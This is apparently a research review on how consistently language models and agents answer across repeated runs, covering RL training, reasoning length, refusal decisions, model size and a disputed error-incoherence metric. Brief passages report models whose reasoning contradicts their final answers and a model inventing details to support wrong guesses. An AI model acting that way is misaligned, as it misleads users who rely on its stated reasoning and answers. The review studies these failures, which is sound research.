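In 2025, Yue and colleagues set off a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. As Rath and colleagues summarise the finding, trained models solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. The gap between the success rates for one attempt and for many therefore shrank, which means the trained models were more consistent. Wu and colleagues give an extreme example using puzzles about family relationships. The base model solved 14% of them in one attempt and all of them within 1,024 attempts, while ProRL solved 84% in one attempt and 88% within 1,024. The gap between the two rates fell from 86 points to 4, but ProRL failed all 1,024 attempts on 12% of the puzzles, each of which the base model had solved at least once. Some of the base model's successes may have been lucky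 guesses, since the automatic check can accept a right answer without checking the reasoning. By contrast, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 widened during training, which can happen when a model starts to solve problems it used to fail every time.

A fall in pass@k can go with either more or less disagreement between runs. Kim and colleagues construct an example with two models and three questions. The first model has success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and the second has 0.5 on all three. The first model is more accurate (60% against 50%) but has a lower pass@256 (0.845 against practically 1). Its success–failure disagreement is also lower, averaging 0.12 against 0.50. The first model's pass@256 is lower because it almost always fails one question, while the second model's is high even though each attempt is as likely to fail as to succeed.

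Pass@k also depends only on the success rate, so it doesn't show how varied the answers are. Rath and colleagues give another reason not to treat it as a measure of variety. Yue's group raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but this restored only part of the pass@k that the model had lost in training.

### Agents that use tools

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found a case where training widened the inconsistency gap. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. In the hardest category of questions, the second search depends on the result of the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first identify the director. They ran each agent 64 times on 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per run.

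| Agent | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Distinct search sequences in 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.363 | 0.77 | 40.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.335 | 0.81 | 45.5 |

The inconsistency gap grew from 41 points to 48. The trained agent also searched in more varied ways. By contrast, a version trained to imitate expert searches used only 14.7 distinct sequences and solved 73 of the questions within 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning traded a little reliability for the ability to solve new problems.

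The evidence for new ability is thin, however. The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained one never did, but failed one that the untrained agent solved. If each of those six questions were equally likely to favour either agent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. The drop in single-attempt success rate is also small and comes from one model trained on 200 problems. Under the formula for ideal training, no success rate falls, so the drop must have a cause that the formula leaves out, such as poor generalisation from so few problems. The result still shows that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee more reliable single attempts.

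A larger search agent from the company Databricks improved more clearly. In *KARL* (2026), its researchers started from the model GLM 4.5 Air and ran it 16 times on each of a set of synthetic training questions. They sorted the questions into those it always solved, those it sometimes solved and those it never solved, and trained only on the middle group. They then ran the trained agent on all the questions:

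- Of the questions it had sometimes solved, 33.3% were now always solved.
- Of the questions it had never solved, 37.2% were now sometimes solved.
- Of the questions it had always solved, 6.4% were now only sometimes solved, and none were never solved.

The first change makes the agent more consistent, and the other two make it less so. Whether its average disagreement rises or falls therefore depends on how many questions of each kind it faces. The second change is still an improvement, and it is expected from the odds of success when a model begins to solve hard tasks. The third may be partly noise, because a question with a true success rate of 99% would have at least one failure in 16 runs about 15% of the time.

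The Databricks researchers also take their results as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than concentrate existing ability. When they trained a version of the agent to write biomedical reports, the best of two attempts after training scored higher than the best of 16 before it.

### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Training can also increase inconsistency within a single response. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from Chinese law exams, where more than one option may be right. The reward depended on the final choice. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 58.5%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the final answer, as judged by another language model, also rose from 7% to 31%. The same training on medical exam questions increased contradictions less, from about 11% to 19%.

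Two kinds of contradiction accounted for most of the increase on the law questions. In one, the reasoning accepted several options as correct, but the final answer included only some of them. In the other, the reasoning settled on one option, but the final answer gave an unrelated one. Cases where the reasoning rejected every option but the answer still picked one increased only slightly. Contradictions appeared in 42% of responses with a wrong final answer and 23% of those with a right one. Lin and colleagues interpret this as hesitation, meaning that the model rules out wrong options less readily, especially on hard questions.

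Their experiment weakens the usual assumption that a reasoning trace nearly determines its answer, though it did not show that final answers varied more between runs. If a trace endorses options A and C and the model then answers only A, another run with the same reasoning might answer C. Runs can also reason towards different answers and then give the same one, so agreement between final answers is poor evidence that the model has reasoned its way to a stable conclusion.

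### Agreement on wrong answers

Users may take agreement between runs as a sign that the answer is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested how far this is justified for search agents. Mehta ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B ten times each on 200 questions that each required facts from several documents. A model counted as consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. This measures agreement in actions, which may differ from agreement in answers.

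Overall, consistency was a useful sign that an answer was correct. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they behaved consistently, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more sequences. But on hard questions, those with an average success rate below 40% across the four models, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the automatic check marked 52 of them wrong.

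That figure overstates how often agreement is misleading. About 30% of the 52 were matching errors, where the model gave a correct answer in a different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne". This leaves about 36 real mistakes, or 60% of the 61 cases. The definition of a hard question also guarantees a high error rate, whether or not the model behaves consistently. Consistent behaviour was still a good sign on hard questions, though far from a reliable one. With a more lenient scoring rule, all four models were 9 to 16 points more accurate on hard questions where they behaved consistently than on those where they didn't.

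Claude was more accurate than Llama, but 61% of its errors occurred on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's. A majority vote over three runs therefore raised accuracy by 0.7 points for Claude and 2.0 for Llama. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. They were then right 87% to 88% of the time, but answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Requiring agreement hardly helped Gemini, whose accuracy was 73.4% when its runs were unanimous and 72.2% on a single run.

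Mehta compared finished models, so we can't tell from these results how much of the agreement on errors comes from reinforcement learning. Rath and colleagues tested this more directly on school mathematics and found that reinforcement learning made wrong answers slightly more alike. To remove the influence of accuracy, they drew four wrong answers per problem from each model, using only problems with at least four. The GRPO model's wrong answers still mostly differed from one another, with an average of 3.49 distinct answers among the four, compared with 3.57 and 3.59 for two models trained to imitate their own correct solutions.

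## Does longer reasoning make runs disagree more?

Runs with unusually long reasoning traces disagree more than shorter runs of the same model on the same question. In ordinary use, the length itself is probably not the cause, because giving a model a larger reasoning budget makes it more accurate and its runs usually agree slightly more. Confusion early in a run could produce both the long trace and the unpredictable answer. However, forcing a small model to continue reasoning after it has finished seems to make its answers less certain.

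The reinforcement-learning results are evidence against a simple link between longer responses and more disagreement. Wu and colleagues found that DAPO-32B's responses became much longer with training while its final answers converged.

### Variation between traces and within them

A reasoning model first samples a trace and then samples an answer that depends on it, so disagreement can arise at either stage. The law of total variance separates the two:

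$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[s\mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid z)\big]$$

Here s is a run's score and z is its trace. The variance between traces, Var(E[s | z]), measures how much the average score changes from one trace to another. The variance within traces, E[Var(s | z)], measures how much scores still vary when runs share a trace. Suppose a model complies with a request 90% of the time on half of its traces and 10% of the time on the other half. The total variance is then 0.25, of which 0.16 is between traces and 0.09 is within them.

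Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured this for refusals. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per request and five final responses per trace. An automatic judge scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table compares the average standard deviation of scores across all responses to a request with the average across responses that share a trace.

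| Model | Same request | Same request and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace roughly halved the standard deviation for the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it for GPT-OSS-20B.

Part of this drop would appear even if the trace had no influence. Suppose 24 of the 25 responses to a request are refusals and one complies fully. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Within four of the five traces it is 0, and within the fifth it is 0.4, so the average is 0.08. This effect can cut the standard deviation by about 59% at most, so it can't account for the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B, but it makes the smaller drops hard to interpret.

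Individual requests give clearer evidence. For a request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten responses from each of five reasoning traces by the DeepSeek Llama model. The model complied fully in all ten responses from two of the traces and refused in all ten from each of the other three. Two runs would therefore disagree about half the time if their traces were sampled separately, but almost never if they shared a trace.

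### How early a run commits itself

The researchers then looked for the point in the trace where the outcome becomes fixed. For each model, they chose 32 requests where different traces led to different outcomes but repeated responses to the same trace agreed. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model generate the rest ten times from each starting point.

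In the DeepSeek Llama model, the variation often disappeared after the first sentence. In one opening to the identity-theft request, the model tried to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 15 completions had an average compliance score of 0.98. In another, the model noted that someone was asking how to commit it, and all 15 completions were refusals. The same two openings gave average scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the DeepSeek Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank more gradually over the trace. That model was trained with reinforcement learning rather than to imitate another model's traces, but it is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

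Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, also found that most runs commit early. They sampled eight traces per request from four open models, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement as the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight responses. Even at the 20% cut, this average was below 0.2 for every model, compared with 0.875 if each response were a coin toss. So among pairs of responses that share the first fifth of a trace, at most about 11% contain one refusal and one non-refusal.

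Even when the value is low, the request alone may determine the outcome, rather than the first fifth of the trace. This seems to be the case for most requests. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the final outcome from the model's internal representation at the first token of the trace. Given one refusal and one compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The text of that token was almost no help in predicting the outcome. Turning the trace off left the majority outcome of 32 runs unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests.

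Traces may seem indecisive long after the outcome is fixed. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the text switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. At about 74% of these switches, at least 95% of the responses sampled from that point already had the same outcome. Making the models think past their natural stopping point did not change the pattern. For refusal decisions, then, most of a long trace can add little disagreement between runs.

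Something similar may hold for problem-solving. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measured redundancy in reasoning traces on benchmarks including MATH500. More than 60% of the reasoning was redundant for every combination of model and benchmark, and the part that mattered was typically within the first five steps.

### Forcing a model to continue

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning increases variance comes from Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*. They tested three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue, repeating this to produce longer traces.

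Accuracy first rose and then fell as traces got longer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 82.2% with its normal traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Accuracy reached 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens and dropped to 70.3% at about 16,000. In one problem, the correct profit from renovating and reselling a house was 70,000 dollars. The model gave this answer with its normal trace and after 5,000 tokens, but answered −10,000 dollars after 12,000 tokens.

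The researchers also measured the entropy of the final answer after each "Wait". On GSM8K, it rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH500, it first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. It then reached 3.0 at about 16,000 tokens, where accuracy was 78.3%. Entropy also rose with trace length in the other two models.

Ghosal and colleagues measured each of these entropies by fixing the trace and sampling several answers from it, so the entropies capture only the uncertainty within traces, not disagreement between complete runs. The refusal experiments suggest that much of the disagreement lies between traces. Forced thinking could in principle raise the uncertainty within traces and lower the disagreement between them, or the reverse.

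The values are also too high to come only from disagreement about the answer. At an accuracy of 78.3%, an average answer entropy of 3.0 nats would require about 90,000 equally likely wrong answers per question, or about 1,300 if the unit is bits. The measure probably includes differences in how the model words its final response. The experiment shows that the output is less certain after a very long forced trace, but not how much more often two runs reach different conclusions.

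### Can variance explain the rise and fall in accuracy?

Ghosal and colleagues explain the accuracy curve with a one-dimensional model. Answers follow a normal distribution with variance σ_π². The reward is a bell curve with variance σ_r², and its peak lies at a distance d from the average answer. With S as the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{e^{-d^2/(2S)}}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}$$

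If the answers centre on the wrong place, spreading them out at first puts more of them near the reward peak, which raises the numerator. Spreading them further puts most of them where there is little reward, and the growing denominator lowers the expected reward. Setting the derivative to zero gives the highest expected reward at σ_π² = d² − σ_r². For example, with σ_r = 1 and d = 3, the expected reward is 0.030 at σ_π = 1, peaks at 0.081 at σ_π = 2.83, and falls to 0.038 at σ_π = 10. If d is no greater than σ_r, any added variance lowers the reward.

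From this, the researchers conclude that the early gains in accuracy are largely an illusion created by randomness. Randomness could produce such a curve under their Gaussian model, but that doesn't establish that it did so here, and the model fits the GSM8K result poorly. The language model already solved 82.2% of the problems, so its answers usually centred on the correct one, and in that case the Gaussian model predicts that added variance lowers accuracy. On the remaining problems, scattered guesses would rarely hit the right number, because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. Yet the error rate fell from 17.8% to 12.7%, more likely because some of the extra reasoning corrected mistakes.

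Longer reasoning could raise or lower agreement between runs, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each further step of reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability c, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability e. As the trace grows, the success rate approaches c/(c + e), which is 90% for the made-up values c = 0.09 and e = 0.01. On a question where the model starts at 50%, longer reasoning then lowers success–failure disagreement from 0.50 to 0.18. On a question it always gets right at first, longer reasoning raises disagreement from 0 to 0.18. Without any corrections, disagreement grows until half the runs fail, then shrinks as nearly all of them fail.

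If c and e are constant, accuracy can move in only one direction as the trace grows. The rise and later fall on GSM8K therefore suggest that slips became more common relative to corrections as the forced trace grew. That would make sense if the model has little training in what to do when it has finished a problem and is told to wait again.

### What error-incoherence measures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied traces of natural length in larger models. Their question was whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. To answer it, they split a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is how far individual runs depart from that average. For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the split is

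$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y\,\|\,\bar f\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]$$

Here f is the probability distribution that one run gives over the options, and y puts all its probability on the right option. The average over runs, f̄, is calculated by averaging the log probabilities and rescaling. CE is the cross-entropy error, which equals minus the log of the probability on the right option. The bias is the KL divergence from f̄ to y, and the variance is the average KL divergence between f̄ and the individual runs. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error.

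The researchers also calculated error-incoherence with the Brier score, the squared distance between f and y. If every run gives a single answer, the Brier variance equals self-disagreement, 1 − Σ p_a², and the Brier error is twice the error rate. This version of error-incoherence is therefore self-disagreement divided by twice the error rate.

The table shows both versions for a question with one right and one wrong answer. The KL version uses 10⁻¹² in place of zero probabilities, as the researchers did.

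| Success rate | Self-disagreement | Error-incoherence (Brier) | Error-incoherence (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Runs disagree equally often at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but error-incoherence is low at 0.1 and high at 0.9. In the KL version, nearly all the error counts as variance once most runs give the right answer. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that runs disagree more unless the variance itself also rises.

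### Longer traces in larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with thinking mode on. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. They took at least 30 samples per question. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of a task's unit tests passed on each run and measured the variance in these results.

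When the questions were sorted by average trace length, or by number of actions for SWE-bench, and divided into equal groups, error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer traces. On GPQA, variance itself also rose with trace length, and faster than bias, so runs disagreed more on the questions with longer traces.

The strength of this evidence varies by task. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples come from three runs with each of ten sets of example questions placed before the real one, so their variance includes the effect of changing the prompt. The SWE-bench and safety results come from repeated runs with the same prompt. But for the multiple-choice safety questions, the researchers show only the question sets with a noticeable trend, which could make the link look more general than it is.

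On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run. Graham and colleagues raise two innocent explanations, that this could reflect ambiguity or indifference. They also dispute the metric, mainly because of what it implies about larger models.

The researchers also asked the safety questions without answer options and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using numerical representations of the text. This spread also generally grew with trace length. But answers that reach the same decision can still differ in content or emphasis, so the spread is weaker evidence of disagreement.

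A fourth experiment trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm, and error-incoherence rose with every step. The models always chose the most likely token, and the variance came from giving them different starting points, so the experiment does not measure disagreement between runs.

### Difficulty as a common cause

Harder questions may cause both longer traces and more disagreement. Hägele and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since accuracy was lower on questions with longer traces, and different models tended to write long traces for the same questions. However, trace length hardly varied across the three hardest levels that human experts had assigned to GPQA questions.

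Trace length reflects difficulty better in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found that accuracy fell as traces got longer in models trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating another model, but not in models with a native thinking mode. The longest traces from models with a native thinking mode were mostly idle reasoning, so length would be a poor indicator of difficulty in those models.

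To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question. They split the samples for each GPQA question at that question's median trace length, and split the SWE-bench runs by number of actions. On both benchmarks, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but nearly the same accuracy. Since the total error was about the same and variance made up more of it, the variance itself must have been larger, which means that runs in the longer half disagreed more with one another.

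Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result, because every question contributes to both halves. But the split does not prove that length causes disagreement, because the researchers did not choose which runs would be long. An early misstep, such as misreading the question or trying an unpromising method, may both lengthen a run while it recovers and make its answer less predictable. On GPQA, the example questions in the prompt could also affect both the length and the answer.

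Critics of the paper also raise the possibility that the difference comes from the questions rather than the models. A short argument may be enough to justify only one or two of the options, while the others need a longer one. Suppose the runs are split by length into two halves, and 60% are right in each. In the shorter half, the other 40% all choose the same wrong option, and in the longer half they are spread evenly over three wrong options. Self-disagreement is then 0.48 among the shorter runs and 0.59 among the longer ones, and error-incoherence by the Brier score is 0.60 and 0.73. In this example, agreement differs because some answers need a longer argument than others, and making a given run longer would not make its answer less predictable.

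### Larger reasoning budgets

Changing the amount of reasoning is a better test of cause. Hägele and colleagues did this through the developers' settings, using low, medium and high effort for the OpenAI models and budgets between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. In the other models, total error fell and variance made up a smaller share of it, so their runs must have disagreed less.

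This is the opposite of what we would expect if length caused disagreement. The budget result and the median split are compatible because they compare different things. Within one budget, the longer runs are the ones that had more trouble. A larger budget gives every run more room, including those that need it to recover from a mistake. Hägele and colleagues stress that natural variation in length is much more strongly associated with error-incoherence than the budget is, but a strong association need not be causal.

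It is unclear why budgets help, because the companies do not publish how their settings work. The researchers suspect that models get better at backtracking and correcting errors. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by counting how often "Wait" appeared in a trace relative to its length. This frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but MMLU questions with more frequent "Waits" had higher error-incoherence. Frequent "Waits", like long traces, may be a sign that the model is having difficulty.

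In the budget experiment, more reasoning within the range allowed by a model's settings did not make most tested models less consistent across runs on graduate-level science questions. The forced-thinking experiment suggests that harm begins when a model has to continue well past the point where it would stop. Because the two experiments used different models and measures, they do not show the exact length at which more reasoning becomes harmful. A trace that is unusually long compared with other runs on the same prompt is still a useful warning for users.

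More reasoning may help less when a question depends on recalling a fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without access to outside sources. For most of them, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. A model can work out a mathematical result by reasoning, but not an arbitrary fact it never learned, such as someone's date of birth.

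Several models answered more questions when they reasoned for longer, but the extra answers were often wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 percentage points from its lowest to its highest effort setting. In 95.0% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at lower effort. Its traces suggest that it stuck with an early guess and invented details to support it. The eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort.

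This could lower agreement between runs or leave it unchanged. If a model used to decline on every run and now guesses, its runs will disagree when the guesses differ. If it gives the same false answer each time, its runs will agree as much as before, but on an error. Zhao and colleagues did not measure which happens.

### Results from newer models

Results on thinking modes since Hägele and colleagues' experiments in the summer of 2025 are mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models on commonsense questions. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was the most consistent, scoring 74.0% for consistency and 80.3% for accuracy. GPT-4o mini was the least consistent, with a consistency score that was 61% of its accuracy. The gap between the two scores was 6.3 points for Opus and 16.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models differ in much more than their use of reasoning, so the ranking does not show what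 thinking contributed.

A test of smaller open models found no gain in consistency from longer reasoning. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gave models written information about a city and repeated each task ten times, varying only the random draws. Thinking modes took 2.6 to 4.6 times as long but changed the share of output that was faithful to this information by at most 2.5 points. Qwen3-1.7B with thinking was the second least stable configuration. On the Hanoi task, the larger Qwen3-14B with thinking rejected a trap outright in two of the ten runs and fell for it completely in another.

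Both studies compare whole configurations rather than long and short runs on the same question. They show that a thinking mode can accompany either high or low consistency, but they do not repeat the median-split comparison.

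## Are larger and newer models more consistent?

Larger models usually give the same answer across runs more often than smaller ones from the same family, at least on multiple-choice questions. This is compatible with a well-known 2026 result that seems to show the opposite, because that result concerns the share of a model's error that varies between runs, which can grow while disagreement shrinks. For agents, success rates rose steadily between early 2024 and mid-2026, but consistency scores improved much less. Those scores understate the improvement because a model that always fails gets a perfect score.

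### Model size and error-incoherence

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested this by measuring how error-incoherence changes with model size. They ran Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters in thinking mode on 5,700 MMLU questions. To approximate levels of difficulty, they sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them and divided them into equal groups.

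Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

To explain the difference, the researchers fitted separate curves to bias and variance. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. If a small model has a bias and a variance of 1 each, and a larger one has a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.5, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 63% even though the variance has halved.

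On the hardest questions, the Gemma 3 family showed a similar trend but Llama 3 did not. Results on GPQA also tended upwards. However, in a fit of error-incoherence to both size and reasoning length for the Qwen3 models, length had a much stronger effect than size.

They also looked for the pattern in a simpler setting by training small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers measured how far from the lowest point it ended up. Bias fell much faster with size than variance, so the larger models learned which point to head for before they learned to reach it precisely. The smallest models stopped following the optimiser's path partway and stalled, which kept their variance down.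 The variance comes from the different starting points, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about repeated decisions.

Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations, by intelligence. Six other people ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. These rankings are impressions, and an entity could rank low for coherence and still make the same decision every time.

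The researchers motivate their work with two possible reasons why size might not help, neither of which they test. The first is that a model generating text is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next. Very few such systems steadily optimise a single goal, and training one to do so may get harder as its range of possible actions grows. The second is that random deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

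### Why the measure rises with accuracy

Graham and colleagues re-analysed the same data and concluded that the formula for error-incoherence could produce the rising trend by itself. In the experiments on model size, each run gives a single letter. The calculation assigns that letter a probability of 1 and the others 0. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, it then replaces each 0 with 10⁻¹², which has a natural logarithm of −27.6.

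The next step averages the log-probabilities over runs. If a share p_c of the runs choose option c, its average log-probability is −27.6 × (1 − p_c). Converting these averages back into probabilities greatly exaggerates the differences between options. If eight of nine runs choose one option and the ninth chooses another, the second option's averaged probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the first's. Even when nine runs split 4, 3 and 2 among three options, the most common option receives 95% of the averaged probability.

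The "average answer" is therefore close to the most common answer. Let p_m be the share of runs that give the most common answer and p_g the share that give the right one. Then

$$\text{error} \approx 27.6\,(1-p_g), \qquad \text{bias} \approx 27.6\,(p_m-p_g), \qquad \text{variance} \approx 27.6\,(1-p_m)$$

When the most common answer is right, p_m equals p_g, so the bias disappears and all the error counts as variance. Error-incoherence is then close to 1 whether the model is wrong once in nine runs or once in a thousand. When the most common answer is wrong, error-incoherence is (1 − p_m)/(1 − p_g), which is less than 1.

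Graham and colleagues demonstrated this by scoring made-up results for nine runs with the original code. The table adds the self-disagreement in each case.

| Runs choosing the right answer | Runs choosing wrong answer B | Runs choosing wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.64 |
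| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.67 |

The model in the first row has the highest error-incoherence, although its runs disagree much less than those of a model that answers at random. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with the Brier score, but the Brier version has a milder form of the same asymmetry.

Across a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. Questions that a model gets wrong the same way every time add only to the number of wrong runs, so they keep a weak model's score low.

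In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a small model gets each of 50 questions right in 80% of runs and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. It departs from its usual answer 10% of the time and is wrong 60% of the time, so its error-incoherence, the ratio of the two, is about 0.17. A larger model gets each of 90 questions right in 95% of runs and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 10. It departs from its usual answer only 4.5% of the time, but its error-incoherence is 0.31 because its error rate is proportionally lower still, at 14.5%.

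### Disagreement falls with size

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data. Three don't depend on which answer is right: answer entropy, self-disagreement and the flip rate (the share of runs that don't give the most common answer). The fourth, the lapse rate, is how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. For each model family, they used the 20% of MMLU questions on which the family's largest model reasoned longest.

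All four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The four measures also fell on GPQA, both on all questions and on the hardest fifth.

The two papers differ more in terminology than in data. Under the approximate formula, variance is the flip rate multiplied by 27.6. So when variance shrinks more slowly than bias, larger models depart from their usual answer less often, and their consistent mistakes decrease even faster. Both changes benefit anyone relying on a single run.

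Error-incoherence is still useful for describing what kind of mistakes remain. A high value means that many of the remaining errors are departures from the model's usual answer, and repeating the question can often reveal them. But calling such a model incoherent is misleading if it gives the same right answer in eight of nine runs.

The re-analysis leaves some uncertainty about how much model size affects consistency. It compares only the smallest and largest models, so disagreement need not fall at every step between them. The example questions in the prompt also varied between samples, so some of the improvement may come from larger models being less sensitive to the examples rather than more consistent on a fixed prompt.

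The re-analysis concerns model size, not reasoning length. When Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, both halves were about equally accurate, so a rise in accuracy can't explain why error-incoherence was higher in the longer half.

It is less clear whether larger models have more consistent preferences. Mazeika and co-workers, as described by Graham and colleagues, gave models thousands of choices between two options and fitted a utility, or numerical value, to each option. The utilities described the choices better as models got larger, which suggests more coherent preferences. But Ajayi and co-workers later found that these preferences become inconsistent when the options change slightly. A model that chooses A over B should also choose an improved version of A over B, but models at every level of capability often failed to do so. A larger model's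 choices may therefore fit a set of utilities better overall and still break this rule.

### Two years of agents

Agents have more opportunities to vary than models answering multiple-choice questions, because each action affects what comes next. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

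The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also attempted 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers calculated outcome consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, then averaged over tasks. The current version of the paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this score.

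The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so in those models the differences between runs come from sources other than sampling, such as rounding errors that can vary with the number of requests a server processes together. They acknowledge that these results may overestimate reliability at ordinary temperatures. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so these models ran at the providers' default settings. If those defaults involve random sampling, the comparison puts reasoning models at a disadvantage.

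Outcome consistency was low to modest for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but performed them in different orders.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. "Reliability" here is the average of three scores, which measure consistency, robustness (for instance, to rephrased instructions and failing tools), and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. On consistency alone, reasoning models showed no significant improvement on τ-bench.

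Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That is possible, but the consistency formula allows a simpler explanation. A model that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score, so a better model that sometimes succeeds gets a lower one. The score rises again only once the model succeeds most of the time. The researchers offer a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, where low accuracy probably led to consistent failure.

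### Separating consistent failure from consistent success

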